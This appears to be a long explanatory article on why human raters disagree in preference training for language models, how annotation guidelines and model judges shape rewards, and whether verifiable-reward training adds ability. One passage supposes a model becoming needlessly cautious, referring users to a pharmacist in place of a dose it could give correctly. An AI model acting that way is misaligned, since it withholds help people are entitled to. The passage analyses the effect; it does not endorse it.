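Two raters may choose different answers to the same prompt for several reasons. One of them may have made a mistake. The prompt may be unclear, so that each answer suits a different reading of it. One rater may like short answers and the other long ones, or they may disagree about whether an assistant should help with the request at all. Ordinary preference training gives each answer one score and treats choices that don't fit the scores as random error, whatever their cause.

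### Why raters disagree

This would do little harm if most disagreements were careless mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether they were, using two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

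The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. Many disagreements had more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
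| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One unclear request was for the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One answer described the server's strengths in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both answers are reasonable readings of the request.

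Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' individual preferences and only a minority come from mistakes. The exact percentages are less certain, because the researchers judged the causes themselves from small samples and agreed with one another only moderately (kappa just under 0.6).

They then tested whether reward models give two answers more similar scores when raters disagree about which is better. When a divisive pair was compared with one on which raters agreed, the single-score models' scores were closer together for the divisive pair between 40 and 49 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority's didn't help.

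Even a perfect reward model would have trouble representing disagreement between raters if it gave each answer a single score. If half of the raters love an answer and half hate it, it wins 50 per cent of its comparisons. An answer that every rater finds exactly as good as its rival also wins 50 per cent, so the model gives the answer and its rival equal scores in both cases.

### Pairs that are hard to tell apart

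Some raters' choices may be close to random. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model in *SEAL* that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,800 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26 per cent of pairs, the model scored the answer the rater had rejected higher, even though it had been trained on those pairs. An earlier version that had not been trained on them did so in 43 per cent.

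The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each answer was helpful and whether it was harmless. On 73 per cent of pairs, its marks favoured neither answer. On the rest, it agreed with the rater on 86 per cent of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had also agreed with the rater, but on only 34 per cent of the pairs where neither had. When the researchers read some of the pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell the answers apart either.

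If raters had chosen at random on 52 per cent of the pairs, a reward model that got everything else right would contradict 26 per cent of the labels. So the figure is compatible with a good reward model and a very noisy dataset. But 73 per cent probably overstates how many pairs are ambiguous, because yes-or-no marks can't separate two helpful answers when one is clearly better. The dataset also records only one choice per pair, so it can't show whether a second rater would have chosen differently. Nor can it show whether GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share a standard of helpfulness that the raters would reject.

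### What a single score loses

Random choices mostly cancel out, but differences in how much people care are harder to handle. Suppose that for 60 per cent of people answer A is worth 2 points more than answer B, while for the other 40 per cent it is worth 5 points less. If each person chooses by the logistic rule, members of the first group pick A 88 per cent of the time and members of the second pick it 0.7 per cent of the time. The share of comparisons that favour A is

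0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 ≈ 0.53

But the average value of giving people A instead of B is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8

Training favours A even though B is better on average. The reward model scores A about 0.12 points higher than B. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, tuning with β set to 0.1 makes it give A 78 per cent of the time.

The comparisons barely reflect how strongly the minority objects, because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone for whom A is 5 points worse already rejects it more than 99 times in 100. If A were 50 points worse for them, the average loss would grow from 0.8 to 18.8 points, but the share of comparisons favouring A would fall only from 53.1 to 52.8 per cent.

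A different population could produce the same data. If everyone valued A 0.12 points more than B, 53 per cent of comparisons would favour A, and A really would be the better answer. With only one comparison from each person, nobody could tell the two populations apart.

### Reward learning as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the general problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and the instruction the rater received. Anthropic, for instance, asked raters for the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others.

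With unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, a reward model provably ranks answers by how often each one beats the others on average. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

Suppose a question has three answers, one short, one medium and one long. Sixty per cent of raters like the short answer best, then the medium, then the long. The other 40 per cent like the medium answer best, then the long, then the short. The short answer beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. The medium answer beats the short one 40 per cent of the time and always beats the long one. Its average is 70 per cent, so it gets the highest reward. Without the long answer, the short one would have got the highest reward. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers raters compared them with.

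Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters, like voters in a Borda count, can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the raters who like short answers falsely claimed to prefer long answers to medium ones, the medium answer's average would fall to 40 per cent and the short one would come first. A paid rater has little reason to do this, but users who rate a product they rely on might.

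The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's opinions vary in the same way about every answer. The two rankings can differ when one answer is much more divisive than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for most users and badly harms those who need the money.

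However, average value isn't obviously the right target. It requires a common scale for how much different people care, and it gives extra weight to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving such a group could be quite dangerous.

### How much value training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can be. They put each person's value for an answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and let s stand for how closely choices follow those values. With s at 1, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. With s at 5, they pick it 99 per cent of the time. Distortion is the average value of the best possible policy divided by that of the trained one, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

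(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is about 1.08 when s is 1 and 2.5 when s is 5, so in the second case a trained model might deliver only 40 per cent of the value it could have. More consistent raters make the problem worse, because someone who nearly always picks their favourite reveals little about how much they prefer it.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum, especially when the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers. Most people love the first, mildly like the second and get nothing from the third, which only a tiny minority loves. Nearly all the comparisons involve the first answer. Because of that minority, the third beats the first slightly more often than the second does, so the reward model ranks the third above the second. If the starting model almost never gives the first answer, the KL penalty keeps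 it rare, and tuning favors the third answer over the second even though it is worthless to almost everyone. In cases like this, the distortion grows exponentially with s.

Nash learning, an alternative, avoids this failure. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in raters' comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the minimum in the formula. These results are for worst cases in invented populations, so they don't show how much value ordinary training loses.

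### What the remedies would do with A and B

The table applies several policies to the earlier example. Values are in points, compared with giving everyone B.

| Policy | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning, β at 0.1 | +1.6 | −3.9 | −0.6 |
| Match the split in opinion (A 60% of the time) | +1.2 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Protect the worse-off group (always B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
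| Give each group its favourite | +2.0 | 0 | +1.2 |

The last policy is the best for everyone, but the developer has to know which group a user belongs to.

A developer can learn what different people want by modeling each rater separately. Repeated choices by the same person show how strongly that person feels, which single choices from many people do not. The developer could then combine the predictions for a chosen panel of raters, giving more seats to the people an answer affects most, though someone still has to decide who sits on the panel.

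This method needs many ratings from each of many people, which few datasets have. InstructGPT's raters each ranked answers to about 800 prompts, but there were too few raters to represent the public. Ali and colleagues' participants were more varied but rated only five answers each. Zhang and colleagues add that earlier work on personalised reward models used disagreements simulated by the researchers, so its results may not hold for real raters.

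### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score, even without data on who the raters are. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version learns either an average and a spread or a probability for each of several possible scores. A wide spread suggests that raters disagree about the answer or were given different instructions for judging it.

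The researchers tested this on Anthropic's combined data, using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. The new models did worse when answers were ranked by average score, at 31 and 32 per cent. When answers were ranked by the bottom 1 per cent of the predicted range, the figures fell to 20 and 13 per cent. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell by two percentage points for one model and stayed the same for the other. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot tuned with those reward models would behave.

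Such caution would lead to the right choice, B, in the example. But it would also lead to B if 98 per cent of people gained 2 points from A and only 2 per cent lost 5, even though A would then be better by 1.86 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues' own models of this kind recognised divisive pairs 58 to 65 per cent of the time, while single-score models did so less than half the time. That is reliable enough to help choose which pairs a person should recheck, but not to decide automatically which ones to drop.

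### Protecting smaller groups

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses what a system knows about its users to give different groups different answers. People belong to several groups at once, so the method learns a policy for each group and blends the policies that apply to a given user. It aims to ensure that no single fixed policy would do much better for any group.

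The researchers tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. The algorithm saw one simulated choice per person, and the researchers checked the results against other people's ratings. For each group, they divided the value of the best fixed policy for that group by the value the group actually got, so a ratio of 1 means no loss.

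| Method | Worst-off group, coffee | Worst-off group, answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Separate treatment of groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, choosing at random gave the worst-off group a better result than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Both methods raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The last column comes from a second test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen characters and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Random choice did badly there partly because two of the explanations were wrong.

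Neither test involved tuning a language model, and the second had no human raters. The method also works only for groups that the developer names in advance and can recognise when the model is in use. A group that makes up 1 per cent of users needs roughly ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10 per cent.

### Matching the population's spread of answers

For some purposes, such as simulating a survey, a developer wants a model's answers to vary as much as people's do. In one American survey, 54 per cent of people called more spending on education a top priority, 34 per cent called it important and the rest gave it less weight. A model that always gave the most popular answer would not reproduce that spread.

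In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce such percentages. On survey questions it had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting only the temperature reduced it to 0.17. Training on one topic usually helped with others, especially related ones such as politics and trust in institutions. The method did less well on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where the model had to generate the answers itself. The distance on those questions, measured on a different scale, fell from about 0.74 to 0.67.

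The training also changed unrelated abilities. After training on the survey questions, the model did worse on a general-knowledge test. After training on the game-show questions, it did better on that test, but it cut about a third of its stories short and told jokes without the punchline. The game-show answers were a few words long, which probably taught the model to stop early. These effects seem to come from the form of the training data, so they don't show that representing more opinions makes a model less capable.

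### When to average

How training should handle a disagreement depends more on its cause than on its size. Averaging works well when the cause is careless mistakes, and Coyne thinks a majority vote can also be defended on questions of fact. When a developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, a majority vote discards the division of opinion that the developer needs to see. If raters have authority to decide, majority rule is the usual starting point. It is easier to accept when people who lose one vote can win others, but a group outnumbered on every prompt may never win.

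Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity more by using all the ratings than by using only the majority's, but keeping every rating doesn't preserve the split between raters in the finished model. In the example with A and B, training used everyone's choices and still favoured A. Either tuning has to preserve the split as well, or the model has to adapt to the user.

When a request is unclear, the model could ask what the user meant, but automatic evaluation discourages this. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge scored answers that asked for clarification 6.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for answers that covered several readings. The judge also picked a winner about as often when raters were divided as when they agreed (74 and 73 per cent of the time on the MultiPref dataset), so a developer who relied on it would not see that raters disagreed.

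On matters of taste and values, the choice of method mainly affects a model's default behaviour, and there is little sign that it makes the model more capable. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues' best model correctly predicted individual raters' choices 66.4 per cent of the time, compared with 66.3 per cent for an ordinary model.

Disagreement between raters matters for a model's ability when one rater notices an error that the others miss. In OpenAI's summarisation experiment, raters working alone found a planted flaw 27 per cent of the time. If four such raters checked a summary independently, at least one would find the flaw 72 per cent of the time, but most of them would find it only 6 per cent of the time, so a majority vote would usually miss it. A developer who recorded each rater's reasons could show the criticism to the other raters before they chose.

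## How annotation guidelines shape what is rewarded

Developers can prevent some disagreement before training starts by telling raters how to choose. If raters follow these guidelines, their ratings reflect the judgement of whoever wrote the guidelines. A rater who likes blunt answers may still pick a gentle one because the guidelines call for it, and the training data won't show that the rater preferred the blunt one.

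### One standard or each rater's own

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines set one standard for raters to apply regardless of their own views, while descriptive guidelines ask for those views. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive guidelines, and a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

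To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to answer whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
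|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters. It is low for two of the groups because chance agreement was high. The figures imply that about four in five of their labels fell in a single category, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 68 per cent of the time.

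People given only a definition agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did, and the same posts tended to cause disagreement in both groups. A developer who writes a brief policy may therefore think raters are applying it when they are mostly applying their own views.

Detailed guidelines can also help raters agree on model answers. For *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained annotators labelled 3,000 answers as safe or unsafe, using guidelines revised over several rounds. All three agreed on 92 per cent of the answers, with a kappa of 0.83. The psychiatrists who scored mental health answers also shared a guide but agreed poorly. It is probably easier to write a clear rule for whether an answer is unsafe than for how empathetic it is.

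Agreement that comes from following shared guidelines doesn't make raters more accurate, since careful raters will all repeat any mistake in the guidelines. But people outside the company can at least read a published standard and object to it. Disagreement is also easier to interpret, because it means a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. When raters give their own views, a developer can't easily tell a difference of opinion from a mistake.

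Röttger and colleagues think either prescriptive or descriptive guidelines can be right, but they warn against failing to choose between them, because the resulting data is neither a survey of opinion nor the product of one standard. In Coyne's terms, prescriptive guidelines suit raters who extend the designers' judgement, and descriptive ones suit raters who provide evidence of what the public thinks.

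### Helpfulness against harm at three companies

When InstructGPT's raters labelled training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first if it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more.

In their published instructions, Ouyang and colleagues made an exception to the evaluation rule. Raters were to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or a loan application. For borderline cases, even these fairly detailed instructions relied on the rater's own preference, since raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

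Suppose a user asks for an advert claiming that a vitamin cures colds. One answer is the advert, and the other explains that the claim is false. Suppose also that raters follow whichever rule they are given 90 per cent of the time, and that the starting model gives both answers equally often. With β at 1, a model trained under the helpfulness-first rule would write the advert 90 per cent of the time, and a model trained under the truth-first rule would write it 10 per cent of the time, even though the raters and their knowledge of vitamins were the same.

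Anthropic avoided asking raters to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), the company had earlier collected separate comparisons for each. For the harmlessness set, raters also wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes that earlier work, has a section on the tension between the two aims in training.

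When a developer trains one reward model on both sets, their relative size helps to settle the conflict. Suppose, for simplicity, that the same two answers appear in both sets, and that raters pick the answer that fits the question they were asked 90 per cent of the time. If raters are asked about helpfulness in 60 per cent of the comparisons, the helpful answer wins 58 per cent of them all, and tuning with β at 0.1 makes the model give that answer 96 per cent of the time. If they are asked about helpfulness in only 40 per cent, the model gives it 4 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore reverse the model's behaviour by changing the mixture, without rewriting any instructions.

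According to *Llama 2*, Meta's reviewers approved an annotation only if it followed the prompt, fitted the conversation, contained no writing errors and avoided a list of forbidden content, such as anything that promoted crime or dangerous behaviour. Reviewers could fix small faults in grammar or style. Under a rule like this, they would reject an answer that promoted a crime, however helpful it was. The approved examples would teach a model to avoid such content, but not how to weigh a slight risk against a large benefit.

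Guidelines can also counter a known bias. OpenAI's evaluation instructions listed overly long or rambling answers as unhelpful. But a rule has to be very effective to cancel a bias that tuning enlarges. If raters following the rule still chose longer answers 52 per cent of the time, a model tuned with β at 0.1 would clearly favour longer answers, as in the "delve" example.

### How much the rules leave to raters

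In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often a set of principles leaves the choice between two answers open. They used Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so they took 21 from a project that had gathered them from the public, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged whether one followed each principle better or there was no clear difference.

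The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, with at least one favouring each answer. In the other pairs, they favoured only one answer or neither. Raters are free to choose when the principles conflict or favour neither answer, but not, in theory, when they favour only one.

Even when the principles agreed on the better answer, raters chose the other one 28.9 per cent of the time on Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, which seems too strong, because the raters had never seen these 21 principles and Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was harmful. GPT-4o labelled which answer the principles favoured, so some of the mismatches may also be its mistakes. Its own choices went against the principles less than 1 per cent of the time, but only because the labels were its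 own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices did so 9.3 per cent of the time on Anthropic's data.

The researchers also ranked the principles by how strongly raters favored them. Whenever two principles conflicted, they recorded which one the rater's choice agreed with, then scored each principle with the same logistic formula that turns comparisons of answers into rewards. On Anthropic's data, no principle won every time, but rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty came near the top, and helpfulness, obedience and free speech near the bottom, roughly as one would expect from raters looking for the less harmful answer.

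Reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons learned much of the raters' ranking of principles. They ordered 14 to 21 per cent of pairs differently from the raters, where 50 per cent would mean no relation between the rankings. But after tuning with those reward models, Mistral disagreed with the raters on 44 per cent of pairs and Llama on 71 per cent, slightly more than before tuning. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that RLHF may fail to pass raters' priorities on to the model.

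However, they measured language models' priorities by asking the models which of two answers was better. Tuning had trained the models to write answers, not to judge them, so a model could follow the raters' priorities in its own writing and still do badly on this test. Razeghi (2026) similarly argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a test with two fixed answers can't show how often a model would ask for clarification, refuse or give a partial answer if it were writing freely.

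### Rating prompts outside one's expertise

Guidelines can also determine who judges an answer. Until December 2024, contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who evaluated Google's Gemini models could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Google then reportedly told GlobalLogic to stop allowing this. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on guidance seen by TechCrunch, quotes the new rule that contractors "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

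One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

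If the ratings are used only for measurement, they don't limit Gemini the way training data might. They could still affect it indirectly if Google uses them to decide which version of a model to release. Engadget doesn't report whether Google does this.

The contractors' notes matter because they let a developer use a rating as evidence about layout but not about accuracy. Suppose one of two medical answers is correct, and the other is wrong but has a tidier layout. Specialists pick the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, while other raters judge by layout and pick it 30 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of each, the correct answer wins 55 per cent of comparisons. With two non-specialists for every specialist, it wins only 47 per cent, so anyone who ignored the notes would conclude that the wrong answer was better.

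### Political instructions

Some instructions concern politics. CBS News cites a Business Insider investigation of documents that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave the "AI tutors" who worked on its chatbot Grok. xAI told them to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also told them that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. A tutor would still have to decide which debates have only one reasonable side.

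The evidence about Apple is more disputed. Politico reported that Apple had revised its guidelines for a subcontractor in Barcelona after Donald Trump returned to office. As MobileSyrup (2025) summarises the report, the new version called for more care with subjects such as diversity programmes, elections and vaccines. According to AppleInsider, Apple and the subcontractor deny that Apple's policy changed, but not that it regularly updates its guidelines. These accounts show what the companies reportedly asked for, but not whether Grok's or Apple's answers changed as a result.

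### What raters believe about the model

Raters' choices may also depend on how capable they think the system is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly. A rater who overestimates the car's driving may reward the cliff road, and the trained car may then drive off the edge.

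The researchers tested this with clips from a driving simulator. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but in one it drove faster and with less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people, excluded those who failed attention checks, and analysed 46 from each group. They counted only choices made with extremely high confidence.

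People who had seen the crash favoured the safer clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The researchers class the effect as small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the one who made safer choices. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

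A simulation suggests how such beliefs could affect training. The researchers trained an agent to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, using artificial raters who assumed that it would make a certain share of its moves at random. When none of its moves were random, the agent scored an average of 7.9 with raters who assumed this and 3.5 with raters who assumed that half were random. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.4 with raters who assumed this and −8.5 with raters who assumed that none were. But when 10 per cent of its moves were random, raters who assumed that none were produced a better agent than raters who correctly assumed 10 per cent.

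The experiment shows that a video can change raters' beliefs enough to affect their choices, but it didn't test whether written instructions can. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations or periodically showing them its latest behaviour, but they haven't tested either approach.

Raters' beliefs about a model may matter less when they compare finished text than when they compare driving clips, because they can see the whole answer, while a clip ends with the car still moving. Even so, a rater who thinks a chatbot often gets drug doses wrong might prefer an answer that refers the user to a pharmacist over one that gives the correct dose. Training on that choice would make the model more cautious even if it could give the correct dose.

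### When a model applies the principles

A developer can also give a model written principles and have it make the comparisons. Anthropic did this in *Constitutional AI*, where a model judged harmlessness and people supplied only the comparisons for helpfulness. This gives the people who write the principles more influence, because no human raters interpret their text to produce the training data, but the result also depends on how the judging model interprets it.

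The people who write the principles can influence the outcome even without ranking them. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model draws one principle at a time when it compares answers. Suppose three principles favour a cautious answer, one favours a more helpful answer, and the model draws each equally often. The cautious answer then wins 75 per cent of comparisons, and a model tuned with β at 0.1 will almost always give it. If the writers merged the three principles into one, each answer would win half the time and training wouldn't favour either.

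When raters interpret an unclear phrase in different ways, their readings may partly average out, but when a single model does the labelling, its reading can affect every label. That reading can depend on how the prompt is worded. In Anahtarci's experiment with instructions for labelling toxic comments, rewording the prompt was enough to remove a measured ambiguity.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

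Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole Model Spec and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. They often disagreed because they interpreted the principles differently.

The results therefore depended heavily on how the researchers combined the verdicts. Among the requests that drew the most varied answers from OpenAI's models, all five models counted as violating the Model Spec on 9.7 per cent if a majority of judges had to object, and on 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection was enough. The choice of judge could similarly change the reward when a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts.

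The requests were deliberately difficult, so the judges would probably agree more about ordinary ones. The judges also weren't always at fault. When Zhang and colleagues examined cases in which all five models failed, they found principles in the Model Spec that directly contradicted each other. Even a better reader can't comply with two contradictory principles, so the spec's writers have to say which comes first or leave the judge to decide.

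Using several judges may not solve the problem, because they can share a bias. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally ranked the 21 principles similarly, and that all three rankings differed from the human raters'. On Anthropic's data, the models ranked 35 to 53 per cent of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the raters.

Developers can test how a model interprets guidelines much as they test a new rater. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) proposes having a model label some examples, comparing its labels with ones known to be correct, and revising the guidelines where the two differ. This can correct misreadings that show up in the examples, but it can't settle cases that nobody anticipated, and Razeghi argues that no list of principles can remove the need for judgement. People also have to supply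 the correct labels, so their mistakes could still affect the model through the revised guidelines.

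## How much of current training still depends on raters

Comparisons by paid raters are now one of several signals developers use to tune models. They also score answers with automatic checks, other language models and written checklists called rubrics. People contribute to all three, but often before the model has written an answer.

| Signal | What scores the answer | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
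| Comparisons | A reward model trained on raters' choices | Raters choose between answers |
| Verifiable reward | A program that checks the final answer or runs tests | Someone supplies the problem and the answer key or tests |
| Model judge | A language model that grades the answer | Developers write the judge's instructions, and human ratings may have shaped the judge |
| Rubric | A language model that checks the answer against criteria | A professional writes the criteria, or a reference answer from which a model drafts them |

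It is hard to find out how much each training signal contributed to a particular product. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says it first trained separate specialist models for its V4 series, using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and then merged them into one by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of others. The model card describes the pretraining text as public and licensed data, but NVIDIA's page for one version of V4 lists both the collection and the labelling of training data as "Undisclosed".

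Kili Technology reports that V4 uses a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to check. It says this reduced the need for human annotation but still required data guided by rubrics. Kili sells data-labelling services, so it has an interest in saying that such data is still needed.

Anthropic evidently still used human comparisons in 2025, because its researchers tested a Claude assistant trained without human labels against one trained on human labels of the quality it used for its products. This evidence doesn't show what share of either company's training depends on raters.

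### A reward from an answer key

Suppose a model has to find the average speed of a train that travels 180 km in 2 hours 15 minutes. The model writes out its working and a final answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the 80 km/h in the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. A solution that divides 180 by 2.15 instead of 2.25, mistaking 15 minutes for 0.15 hours, arrives at about 83.7 and gets a reward of 0.

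With GRPO, the policy writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution's reward becomes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The right solutions have an advantage of about 1.29 and the wrong ones about −0.77, so training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that problem from the reward.

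When training checks a model's final answer against an answer key, someone still has to write the problem and work out the answer, and training would reward answers that match any mistake in the key. But no rater has to follow the model's working. The same is true of code that has to pass a set of tests.

The program doesn't check the working either, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets the full reward. Developers can score each step instead, but this usually requires experts to mark where solutions go wrong. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a model to find the first wrong step without expert labels, using a language model's own estimates of whether each step was correct.

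### Whether checked answers add ability

Researchers agree that training with verifiable rewards can make a model answer correctly more often, but they disagree about whether it lets the model solve problems that the base model could not.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

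pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a trained model with 32 billion parameters did better than its base model on the first attempt. With 128 attempts, the base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems. They conclude that this kind of training doesn't enable a model to solve problems its base model couldn't, whereas distillation from a stronger model can.

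*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes ruling out lucky answers by counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and argues that verifiable rewards do promote correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the school mathematics results, but the check covered only six or seven competition problems.

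Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. The total number of solvable problems therefore fell, even though the model could now solve some new ones.

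They blame the losses on too much training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, first-attempt success on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, success within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. (Their method still penalises the failed attempts in such a group, which GRPO does not.)

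A refined version of this method mostly prevented losses. Compared with the base model, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts changed by 0.4, 0 and 0.2 percentage points on three benchmarks. It rose by 10 points on the fourth, AIME 2025, but that is a gain of only three problems out of 30.

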